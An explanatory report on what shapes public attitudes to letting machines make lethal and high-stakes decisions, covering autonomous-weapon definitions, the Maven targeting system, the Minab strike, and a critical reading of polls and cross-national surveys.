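# What shapes public judgments about delegating lethal and high-stakes decisions to machines

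## What is being delegated, and how attitudes to it are measured

Armies, hospitals, parole boards and welfare offices use software in decisions that can deprive a person of life, health, liberty or income. Delegating such a decision means letting the machine search for options, choose among them, or carry out the choice. Political scientists and psychologists study how ordinary people judge this, mostly with polls and experiments. Much of their research is about weapons. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013. Campaigners for a ban argue for it by citing public opposition, partly because the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience".

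When the United States began its air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026, it relied on the Maven Smart System, software that identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons for them, according to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). In the same months, the Pentagon was in a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons.

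### One air strike under four arrangements

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a missile launcher that enemy fighters have parked beside a village. A person or a machine has to find the launcher, distinguish it from a truck, select it as the target, choose a weapon, and then fire or hold back. The arrangements below all involve these steps and differ in whether a person or a machine takes each one.

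With a remote-controlled drone, a pilot at a distant base watches the video, recognises a launcher, chooses it as the target and fires. The aircraft may navigate, land or refuel by itself, but people still control the selection and attack of targets, as Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka point out in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, an experimental study of US opinion.

Decision support delegates the search for targets to software, which goes through satellite images and drone video, marks objects that look like launchers, and suggests what to attack and with what. An officer picks from the suggestions and gives the order. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes public demonstrations of Maven that follow this pattern. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around a potential target on the user's screen. The user selects it,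 compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. The officer still chooses the target but no longer draws up the list, and a building that the software has mislabelled reaches the officer as a recommended target. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned that, in the first weeks of the war, it was still unclear how far US forces had relied on such lists in Iran.

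With a human in the loop, the machine also chooses the target. It finds the launcher and prepares the attack, but cannot act until a person approves. Decision support also requires a person's consent, but there an officer has to build the attack from the machine's suggestions rather than just accept or refuse one it has already put together. The Altius, a drone from the US arms maker Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself. Its operator makes the final call to engage or abort, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive recounted in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

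A fully autonomous weapon, under the Pentagon definition quoted by Just Security, is one that can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator once someone has switched it on. The people who launch it still decide to attack a certain type of object in a certain area, but they no longer decide whether to hit a particular vehicle next to a particular house. One example, Israel's Harpy, dates from the early 1990s. It dives on enemy radars that fit its preset parameters, and the crew that launched it can't override it once it has found one. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence describes as autonomous and which can reportedly use AI to select and attack targets without a radio link.

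In an intermediate case, a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene, but the machine can attack without needing approval. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition, which counts these operator-supervised weapons as autonomous. If the operator is distracted, a weapon that needs approval does not fire, while a supervised one can still attack.

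Real weapons do not always fit neatly into one of these categories. The Altius could plausibly operate as an autonomous weapon, but its design and the operator's instructions keep a person in the loop. Just Security describes another case, in which an officer approves an attack on a formation of tanks seen 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks in the area, it is hard to say whether the officer or the drones selected those targets.

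A person's presence does not guarantee meaningful human control. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a survey of attitudes to six military uses of AI in nine countries, says such control requires someone who understands what the system is doing, can step in when it goes wrong and bears responsibility for the outcome. Time pressure can reduce this to a formality. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours in Iran, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Each target may have had far more time than that if many teams worked in parallel and prepared targets in advance, but the pace explains why people ask what approval involved.

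The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but "appropriate" has no agreed definition. The directive subjects most new autonomous weapons to review by senior officials but does not ban them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that President Trump has since ordered the department to update the directive by early September 2026. If specialists use these words in different senses, survey respondents who see the phrase "autonomous weapon" without an explanation are unlikely to all picture the same thing.

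### The same steps in a hospital and a prison

Civilian decisions break down in a similar way.

| Arrangement | Medical scan | Parole decision |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | A radiologist reads the scan and decides whether the patient needs a biopsy | Board members read the file, hear the prisoner and decide on release |
| Decision support | Software marks a suspicious spot; the radiologist makes the diagnosis | Software estimates the risk of a new offence; the board weighs it with everything else |
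| Human in the loop | Software drafts the diagnosis and the referral, which take effect only when the radiologist signs | Software proposes release or refusal, which takes effect only when a board member approves |
| The machine acts alone | Software clears the patient or books the biopsy, and no doctor looks at the scan | Software releases the prisoner or keeps the prisoner in custody |

The cases differ in ways that matter for public attitudes. A biopsy will often show whether a scan was read correctly, but a prediction that a prisoner will reoffend cannot be tested while the prisoner stays in custody. Many people also think that parole should depend on remorse or what the prisoner deserves, as well as on risk. A patient can ask for a second opinion and a prisoner may be able to appeal, but the people beside the missile launcher can do neither.

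### Three questions that often run together

Someone who objects to one of these arrangements may be asking whether the machine would decide well, whether it may decide at all, or who answers for the result. All three questions apply to a strike on the first day of the Iran war, when two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people dead, 123 of them children. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, that Maven included it among the recommended targets, and that some staff at US Central Command put too much confidence in the recommendations (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

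Whether a machine would decide well is a factual question, answered by comparing it with people working under the same conditions. A human analyst with the same outdated record might have made the same mistake at Minab. Public evidence on the comparison is thin and contested. CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but its performance figures cover speed and staffing, not errors. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's AI targeting reduced harm or improved accuracy. Rosendorf and colleagues call objections to a machine's performance contingent because they rest on the limits of current technology, which a better machine could in principle overcome.

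Whether a machine may decide to kill at all is a moral question that better sensors cannot settle. One common view is that a machine does not understand what it means to take a life, so it treats the person it kills as a data point, and the victim cannot appeal to anyone's humanity. Critics reply that it may make no difference to the dead whether a person or a machine chose them, that human soldiers often fail to meet the same standard, and that fewer mistaken killings would outweigh the indignity of being killed by a machine. Someone who firmly holds the moral objection can accept that a machine makes fewer mistakes and still oppose letting it decide.

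A responsibility gap is a harm caused by a machine for which no person can fairly be blamed. Those who argue that such gaps exist say it would be unfair to punish commanders for what they could neither foresee nor control, and pointless to punish a machine, which is not a moral agent. Opponents answer that armies already spread responsibility along a chain of command, and that programmers and commanders remain answerable if they failed to do what was needed to prevent the harm. Minab looks more like a case of responsibility spread among many people than a true gap. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final call, but those who kept the records, those who trusted the list and those whose staff cuts helped keep civilian-harm specialists from assessing the site may all have had a part in it. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October 2026.

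A poll that asks only whether people support or oppose a weapon combines all three questions into one number. Researchers have borrowed several ideas from psychology to separate them. Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. The condition about performance matters because someone who picks a human pilot in the belief that the machine makes more mistakes is only trying to avoid mistakes. Mind perception is the degree to which people credit something with agency (the capacity to think and plan) and experience (the capacity to feel). It may affect whether people think a machine is fit to judge and whether they blame it afterwards. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question describes the matter or which considerations it mentions, as when one questionnaire refers to "killer robots" and another to "defensive systems".

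### How researchers measure attitudes

A pollster asks every respondent the same question and reports how many gave each answer. How well the result represents a whole country depends on how the pollster found the respondents. In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random, for instance from a list of addresses, so that everyone in the population has a known chance of selection. The pollster can then calculate the sampling error, which is about three percentage points either way with 1,000 respondents and an even split. Refusals and badly worded questions add errors that this figure doesn't include.

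An opt-in online panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for pay. It is cheaper and faster than a random sample, but nobody knows each person's chance of being included. Rosendorf and colleagues recruited 999 US adults in June 2022 through Prolific, an opt-in platform that tends to attract people who are younger, more liberal, more educated and more often male than the country as a whole. They set quotas for gender and party, but their sample still differed somewhat from the population in education and party identification. The quotas also didn't correct for other traits, such as an unusual liking for technology.

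The study was a survey experiment in which randomly chosen groups read different versions of a vignette, a short invented scenario. In it, a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria learns of a suspected training camp in a village. Its commander can send a remote-controlled drone or one "controlled by a computer program that, once activated, decides which target to hit". All respondents read that the strike might kill civilians by mistake. One group read nothing more. Three groups read differing figures for how often each drone mistakes civilians for insurgents, and a fifth read that the risk was equal and that officers would be held to account for unlawful deaths. Everyone then said which drone the commander should use.

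Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the text they read. This holds even on an opt-in panel, although the size of the effect may differ in the wider public. But readers fill gaps in a vignette with their own assumptions, so if the text doesn't mention error rates, they may still think one drone is more accurate than the other. People who want no strike can't say so if they can only choose between two drones. And opinions formed in a few minutes about an imaginary village in Nigeria might change in a real war with casualties.

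Researchers who measure many things can nearly always find some pattern afterwards and present it as what they had expected. Preregistration guards against this by having them record their hypotheses and planned analyses in a dated file before they collect the data. Jungherr and colleagues, for example, registered a plan to combine trust in China, Russia and the United States into one index. When they later analysed each country separately, they labelled those results exploratory so that readers could give them less weight. Preregistration does not fix a poor question or a sample that leaves out relevant people.

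Many of these experiments report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. Odds are the share of people who give an answer divided by the share who do not. Suppose 20% of people who read one text support the weapon, and 50% of people who read a second text do. The odds are 20/80, or 0.25, in the first group and 50/50, or 1, in the second, so the odds ratio is 1/0.25, or 4. Support itself is two and a half times as high, not four times, and the gain is 30 percentage points. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference between the groups, and a ratio below 1 would mean less support among readers of the second text.

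Researchers use the measure because logistic regression, a standard method for analyzing yes-or-no answers, produces it directly and can adjust it for factors such as age and education. But the same ratio can describe very different changes. A rise from 50% to 80% also gives a ratio of 4, and so does a rise from 1% to just under 4%, which would leave almost everyone opposed.

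## Opinion polls on AI weapons

Pollsters have asked the public about autonomous weapons since 2013, mostly in the United States. Opponents have usually outnumbered supporters, but the margin varies widely depending on the question. In one case, adding a single condition to the question put supporters ahead.

### Polls from 2013 to 2021

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ran one of the first national polls in May 2013, a month after activists launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. YouGov surveyed 1,000 American adults online, matched to the population on traits such as age, race, education and party. In Carpenter's *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013), respondents first read that people pilot drones remotely, but that several nations were developing weapons that could make "targeting and firing decisions without a human in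 the loop". They then said how they felt about the trend toward using such weapons in war. In total, 55% opposed it (39% strongly and 16% somewhat), 26% favoured it and 18% were not sure. A second question described the campaign for a treaty that would require human involvement in every decision to kill, which 53% supported and 19% opposed, while 28% were unsure.

Critics had accused campaigners of using the phrase "killer robots" to frighten people. Carpenter therefore randomly varied the wording between such language and more neutral terms, and found no significant difference, according to a university press release, *Survey shows widespread public opposition to 'killer robots'* (2013). If about 500 people saw each version, however, the survey could easily have missed a five-point difference. The release also reports that 73% of active-duty military personnel disapproved of the weapons.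 That figure is very rough, because a sample of 1,000 American adults normally includes only a handful of serving troops.

The polling company Ipsos asked people in many countries the same question in January 2017, late 2018 and the winter of 2020–21. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the second and third surveys. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Ipsos, 2021) gives the wording. Respondents read that the United Nations was reviewing the "strategic, legal and moral implications" of weapons that, unlike current drones, could select and attack targets without human intervention. Ipsos then asked how they felt about "the use of such lethal autonomous weapons systems in war". The mention of a UN review may have hinted that something was wrong with the weapons. The text is otherwise clear and describes a fully autonomous weapon in the strict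 sense.

The latest survey covered 20,505 adults in 28 countries. On average, 61% were opposed, 21% were in favour and 17% had no opinion. The 2018 average was also 61%, up from 56% in 2017, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (2019). Part of that rise could come from the countries Ipsos added between the two surveys. In the United States, 52% were opposed in 2018, The Journal reported. In ten of the 28 countries, including India, China and Russia, the people Ipsos reached online were more urban, educated or affluent than the general population.

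Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons, and they could give more than one. Two-thirds (66%) said that the weapons cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Some 53% worried that the weapons would be "unaccountable", 42% feared technical failures and 24% thought the weapons would be illegal. The shares for the top two reasons hardly changed between surveys. Amnesty International USA reported 66% and 54% in 2018. These answers correspond roughly to the questions of whether a machine may decide at all, who is accountable for the result and whether the machine would decide well. Only opponents were asked, so those who gave the moral objection, the most common reason, made up about 40% of everyone in the survey.

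### American polls since 2025

Gallup surveyed 3,128 American adults online between April 25 and May 5, 2025, for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American technological competitiveness. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 48% opposed US development of AI-enabled autonomous weapons for use in conflicts with other countries, and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked about the case in which other nations develop such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. Strong support doubled to 25%, as Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) noted. The share without a view barely changed, from 13% to 15%, so the net shift was from opposition to support.

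The condition in Gallup's second question was already partly real, because Israel had the Harpy and Russia the V2U. Respondents who knew this could have had foreign weapons in mind when they answered the first question, while for others the second question raised a new and alarming possibility. The result still shows that many Americans who say they oppose these weapons would accept them under some circumstances. About a third of the public remains opposed even if a rival already has them.

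Favourable information can shift answers in a similar way. The Ronald Reagan Institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) covered 2,507 adults in October and November 2025. As quoted in Liberty Nation's *Five Take Aways From the Reagan National Defense Survey*, 27% called greater integration of AI into US military systems a good idea, up from 20% in 2023. Support rose to 38% after respondents learned that experts believe AI could give the country a strategic advantage. The question covered all military uses of AI, most of which are not weapons.

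Gallup and Carpenter both asked people whether they were for or against. Morning Consult offered a middle position in a survey of 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes technological innovation. The survey took place on February 25, 2026, three days before the air campaign against Iran began. According to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 49% wanted the United States to research AI-controlled weapons but not deploy them. Another 21% supported developing and deploying them, and 13% opposed even research. The largest group would have had no obvious answer to Gallup's question, since "development" can mean either studying a weapon or preparing to use it. People with this view are probably split between Gallup's supporters and opponents.

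In the same survey, 79% said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Morning Consult also asked whether companies may restrict military use of their AI, as did Change Research in *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). That question concerns who should set the limits, which is separate from whether the weapons should exist.

On March 19–23, 2026, three weeks into the war, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 adults, "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" The poll found 51% opposed and 36% in favour (*The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Live interviewers telephoned a random sample, which avoids the main weakness of opt-in panels.

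Quinnipiac's sample is better than most, but its question does not specify whether a person approves the target. "Using AI to select military targets" could describe either decision support or a fully autonomous weapon, so a respondent who accepts only decision support had to guess which one Quinnipiac meant. The 51% therefore doesn't measure opposition to fully autonomous weapons or to what US forces were doing in Iran.

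Several later polls cover AI in general. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), which summarizes a June survey of 3,152 adults, focuses on trust, skills and the economy and gives no update on weapons. A second edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, is indirectly relevant. It found that 52% of Americans were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. Opposition to military AI may therefore stem partly from distrust of the people in charge of it.

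### One poll's wording, worked through

Morning Consult surveyed 2,200 adults on March 6–8, 2026, for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that campaigns for rules on AI. The group's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) includes the full questions and the number of people who gave each answer, so readers can check the answers against one another.

The first question was whether respondents agreed that decisions on lethal force "should involve meaningful human judgment, not be left entirely to" AI systems. Of the 2,200 respondents, 1,661 agreed (75%), 233 disagreed (11%) and 306 were not sure (14%). The next question was whether AI weapons "should ever be allowed to decide on their own" to take a life in war, with no human making the final decision. On this question, 632 people (29%) strongly or somewhat agreed, and 1,250 (57%) disagreed.

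At least 93 respondents, about 4% of the sample, said both that lethal decisions need human judgment and that a weapon may make them without a human. Of the 2,200 respondents, 1,661 agreed with the first statement and 539 did not. Even if all 539 were among the 632 who said yes to weapons that decide alone, the other 93 must have given both answers. The true number could be as high as 632, and only the individual answers could settle it. Morning Consult weighted the counts to match the population, so 93 is not an exact head count.

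Some of these people may have meant both answers. The first question is about how such decisions should be made in general, while the word "ever" in the second prompts people to consider exceptions. Someone could want human judgment in war as a rule and still let a ship's defences fire automatically at incoming aircraft when nobody has time to react. A person might also think that the officer who launches an autonomous weapon has already exercised meaningful judgment.

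Agreement bias is another possible explanation. Some respondents tend to agree with any statement they see because they are in a hurry, want to be polite or have no firm view. The first question is prone to this bias because it presents only one side, and few people would oppose "meaningful human judgment". Pollsters can reduce the problem by offering two opposing statements and asking people to choose one.

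The second question begins "Do you believe", so the natural answers are yes and no, but the options run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". A respondent who has just clicked "strongly agree" to support human judgment might click it again to mean that a human should make the final decision, but that answer would count as support for weapons that decide alone.

Answers to two other questions in the poll suggest that the 29% is too high. Morning Consult asked, in nearly identical words, whether a human operator must approve the use of lethal force before an AI-powered military system can kill. This time the answer labels fitted the questions, and about 73% said yes to each while about 13% said no. Agreement bias would inflate support for human approval in these questions, but it would inflate support for autonomous weapons in the question about weapons deciding alone. The true share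 of Americans who would let such weapons decide alone may therefore be between 13% and 29%, and the poll data don't allow a narrower estimate.

Anyone reporting a poll must also choose whether to count people who are "not sure". Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021) gave the opposition in the last Ipsos survey as 62%, and then as 75% of those with a firm opinion. The second figure leaves out the 17% who were unsure and divides the 62% opposed by the 83% who either opposed or supported the weapons. Using 75% as an estimate for the whole public assumes that the undecided would split like everyone else. Carpenter wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that many unsure respondents in 2013 leaned toward caution when they explained their answers. Others may never have considered the matter. The number of unsure answers also depends on the poll's format. A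 web form usually shows a "not sure" button, while Quinnipiac's interviewers read out only "support" and "oppose", so people had to volunteer that they had no opinion.

The poll's sponsor, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants limits on military AI, and two of its leaders had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Its press release, *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026), led with the 75% and left out the 29%. It also attributed the findings to "American voters", although the sample was of all adults. Still, the organisation published the full results, which made it possible to check the headline. A later survey of Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) used more leading wording. One question claimed that President Trump could force China to accept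 American rules on AI, including rules to keep terrorists from using it to build biological weapons, and then asked respondents whether they would support the president. Readers can learn little from the answers about what Republicans think of AI.

One-sided wording can also favour the weapons. In April 2026, YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) asked 1,120 adult citizens from an opt-in panel whether they agreed with statements that Palantir, the company behind Maven, had posted on X. One began "The question is not whether AI weapons will be built" and predicted that America's adversaries would not pause for "theatrical debates". Some 60% agreed, 12% disagreed and 29% were not sure. Someone who dreads AI weapons could agree with every prediction in the statement, and could also have agreed six weeks earlier that lethal decisions need human judgment. A campaigner for the weapons could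 still present the result as a large majority in favour.

### Differences by party, sex and age

Quinnipiac's question about selecting targets was vague, but the pollster used the same wording for everyone, so the results can show how much groups differ.

| Group | Support (%) | Oppose (%) | No opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 36 | 51 | 13 |
| Republicans | 56 | 27 | 17 |
| Independents | 36 | 56 | 8 |
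| Democrats | 20 | 72 | 8 |
| Men | 42 | 48 | 10 |
| Women | 29 | 55 | 15 |
| Generation Z (born 1997–2008) | 24 | 69 | 7 |
| Millennials (1981–1996) | 27 | 60 | 13 |
| Generation X (1965–1980) | 42 | 47 | 12 |
| Baby boomers (1946–1964) | 49 | 40 | 12 |
| Silent Generation (1928–1945) | 47 | 32 | 21 |

The margin of error is 3.3 points for the whole sample and more than twice that for a subgroup a fifth that size. The gaps between Democrats and Republicans, and between the youngest adults and the boomers, are far too wide to be due to chance, but the two-point difference in support between boomers and the Silent Generation could easily be.

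Party makes the largest difference here, but it has not always done so. In 2013 Carpenter found majorities against autonomous weapons across the political spectrum, with the strongest opposition at the far left and the far right. A month before Quinnipiac's interviews, 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans told Morning Consult that a human should always make the final decision on lethal force. In the same poll, 35% of Republicans supported deployment, compared with 16% of Democrats. Republicans were also split, with 48% saying that the country must develop these weapons to stay ahead of its adversaries and 34% wanting a ban. Members of both parties seem to agree that humans should keep control but disagree about how far to trust the military with the technology. Quinnipiac asked about "the military" during a war that a Republican president had started, so the answers may also reflect opinions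 of the war and the president.

Women support military AI less than men do, but they are not always much more likely to oppose it. Part of the difference comes from more women not taking a side. In the last Ipsos survey, 26% of men and 17% of women were in favour, while 60% of men and 63% of women were opposed, and more women were unsure. In Carpenter's poll, men were slightly more likely to oppose the weapons, because more women said they did not know enough. In Quinnipiac's poll, the gap between men and women was 13 points in support and seven in opposition.

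The findings on age are inconsistent. Across the 28 Ipsos countries, opposition rose with age, from 54% of people under 35 to 69% of those aged 50 to 74. In the American polls of 2025 and 2026, older adults were more favourable than younger ones. Ipsos asked people in many countries in 2020 about a weapon that acts without human intervention, while Quinnipiac asked Americans in 2026 about AI and targets. Any of these differences could account for the reversal. Age is also correlated with party in the United States, where older people lean more Republican, and a simple breakdown can't separate the two. The polls do show that people who grew up with digital technology aren't necessarily more comfortable with its use in war.

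### Reasons and stability

A poll with a sound sample and clear wording can show which way opinion leans and how much groups differ. Most Americans want a person to make the final decision to kill, and few want fully autonomous weapons in use now. Polls are much less reliable for learning why people hold these views, because respondents readily accept the reasons pollsters offer. Opponents in the Ipsos poll chose the objection that these weapons cross a moral line most often, well ahead of technical failure. Yet 75% of ITIF's respondents agreed that AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, which is an objection to performance. In July 2026, 73% of Americans told YouGov that they do not trust AI to make ethical decisions, and 11% said they do. Some of the 73% may think AI would make such decisions badly, and others may think it should not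 make them at all. None of these polls measured how many opponents would change their minds if a weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

Individuals can change their views even when the total stays steady. Ipsos reported 61% opposition twice, two years apart, which could happen if nobody changed sides or if many people switched in both directions. Pollsters can only tell which by interviewing the same people again. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this with general questions about AI for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), interviewing 1,241 adults in February–March 2026 and again in June–July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%. But the correlation between a person's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that the first answer perfectly predicted the second and 0 that it did not help predict it. Many people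 had moved at least a little on the scale in four months, though some of that movement will be careless answering rather than a change of mind.

On new data centres in their area, the correlation was 0.55 and the total also changed, with opposition rising from 49% to 61%. Opinions on AI weapons could be less settled than these, since few people encounter such weapons in daily life and 56% of ITIF's respondents had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. But they could be firmer among people who think a machine should never decide to kill.

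## Surveys that compare countries and trace the sources of support

A poll with questions only about AI weapons cannot show whether people who oppose them dislike AI, dislike war or object to machines that kill. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, raised this problem in Duck of Minerva's *building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). Someone who opposes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones, so the answers mix views of autonomy with views of weapons. Researchers can separate these views by asking the same people about AI, military force and killing by machines, then checking which answers correlate with support for AI weapons. Few have done so in several countries at once. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that 28% covered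 the United States and only 10% compared countries.

Researchers usually trace the sources of support with linear regression. Suppose that people who like AI also tend to be readier to use military force, and that both groups support military AI. A simple comparison can't show which view matters. Regression in effect compares people who differ in how much they like AI but are equally ready to use force, and vice versa. It gives each belief a coefficient, which is the difference in support that goes with a given difference in that belief when all the other measured beliefs are the same.

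A coefficient does not show that the belief causes the support. The support may instead lead to the belief, as when someone impressed by drones in Ukraine later decides that AI is good for society. Or an unmeasured trait, such as a general trust in engineers, may cause both. Random assignment would rule out these possibilities, but researchers cannot randomly assign people to hold hawkish views.

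### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

In the largest survey of this kind, by Jungherr and colleagues, Ipsos questioned 1,000 people online in each of nine countries between January 28 and March 2, 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses were non-lethal: searching satellite images for enemy supply routes, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three involved lethal force: identifying potential targets for future air strikes, suggesting ways to attack during combat, and running a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

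The table gives the average rating for four of the six uses.

| Country | Finds supply routes | Identifies air-strike targets | Suggests attacks in combat | Destroys enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 |
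| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 |

In every country, the autonomous system got the lowest rating of the six, and the three lethal uses as a group rated below the three non-lethal ones. Jungherr and colleagues describe the public as conditionally permissive. They give the midpoint of the scale as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. The British rating of the autonomous system is slightly below 4, on the disapproving side, and every other average in the survey is above it.

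Americans' ratings of the autonomous system varied widely, so an average just above 4 doesn't mean that most people were mildly in favour. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average, was 1.97, close to the 2 that would result if each of the seven answers were equally common. Chinese respondents agreed with one another more, with a standard deviation of 1.43.

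The wording of the items matters too. The autonomous weapon in the survey is a defence system that destroys enemy units on a battlefield, where respondents may assume there are no civilians. A weapon that hunts for people in a city would probably have rated lower. The autonomous weapon is also the only item described as acting "without human intervention", which may partly explain its especially low rating. Respondents aren't told whether anyone supervises its supposed non-lethal counterpart, the drones that disrupt communications. Adding the phrase to the drones' description might have lowered their rating too. Jungherr and colleagues also class suggesting attacks during combat as having a human in the loop, although software that only makes suggestions is closer to decision support.

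The share of "cannot assess" answers ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. About 12% of all respondents rated none of the six uses. People with a principled objection to killing by machines were more likely to be in this group, as were women, older people and the less educated. The averages in the table leave this group out, so they probably overstate public support a little.

### Which beliefs go with support

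The survey measured each belief with several statements. Three expressed principled opposition: that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. The statements on benefits were that AI would help the economy grow, help governments plan and manage crises, help parties communicate with voters, and help humanity deal with threats to its existence. The statements on risks covered unemployment, loss of control over our lives, manipulation of voters, and danger to humanity.

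The figures below are standardised so that beliefs with different spreads can be compared. Each shows how many points higher or lower a person's rating is likely to be, on the scale from 1 to 7, than that of someone who is one standard deviation lower on the belief and the same on everything else.

| Belief | Average of all six uses | Autonomous lethal system only |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | +0.63 | +0.74 |
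| Military force is acceptable (hawkishness) | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| AI is risky for society | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| The international order works | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| China, Russia and the US act responsibly | −0.03 | +0.11 |
| Machines must not decide to kill (principled opposition) | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Across all six uses, people who see AI as beneficial are much more supportive, hawks are somewhat more supportive, and principled opposition makes no detectable difference. This last result makes sense because five of the six uses don't have a machine deciding to kill, and someone who thinks that no machine should make that decision has no reason to object when software recommends an evacuation route. When Jungherr and colleagues looked at the autonomous system alone, in an analysis they had not preregistered, principled opposition did lower support.

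Even there the effect is modest. Other things being equal, the model's predicted rating of the autonomous system is only about 0.4 points lower for someone who agrees as strongly as possible with all three statements of principle than for someone who is neutral on them. The same difference in views of AI's benefits goes with a gap of about 1.6 points.

Surprisingly, people's moral objections to a weapon predicted little about how they rated it. Principled opposition varied almost as much between people as views of AI's benefits did, so the weak link is probably not due to near-universal agreement. More likely, many respondents did not connect the principle with the example. Americans gave the statement that machines should never decide over life and death without human control an average of 6.05, then rated a system that kills without human intervention at 4.31. Some may have pictured a shield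 against incoming attackers, or assumed that the officer who switches it on is in control. In Morning Consult's poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, some people were similarly inconsistent, accepting both human judgment and weapons that decide alone.

The strong result for benefits may come partly from overlap between the questions. Two of the four statements, about managing crises and threats to humanity's existence, could bring war to mind, and a respondent who already thinks AI will help defend the country has a reason to agree with them. The researchers conclude that everyday experience of AI may shape opinion on military AI more than fear of killer robots does. That is plausible, but they measured beliefs about AI, not people's experience of using it.

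Age and nationality explained less. Among people with the same beliefs, someone 40 years older rated the six uses about a third of a point higher. The recent American polls also found more support among older people, but in the 28-country Ipsos survey opposition rose with age. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support, and the measured beliefs and demographics explained roughly half of that. Chinese respondents, for instance, were the most optimistic about AI and the most hawkish. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that an experiment by Rosendorf and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China also found similar reactions across countries, in that case to information about a weapon's risks. The survey's nine countries do not include Ukraine, Russia, Israel or India, where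 people may have had very different reasons to think about these weapons.

### Why worry about AI goes with support

Jungherr and colleagues predicted that people who see AI as risky would be less supportive of military AI. Instead, among people who thought equally well of AI's benefits, those who saw more risk were more supportive. This shows that worry by itself does not turn people against military AI. Worried people as a whole may not be more supportive, though, because many of them may see few benefits in AI.

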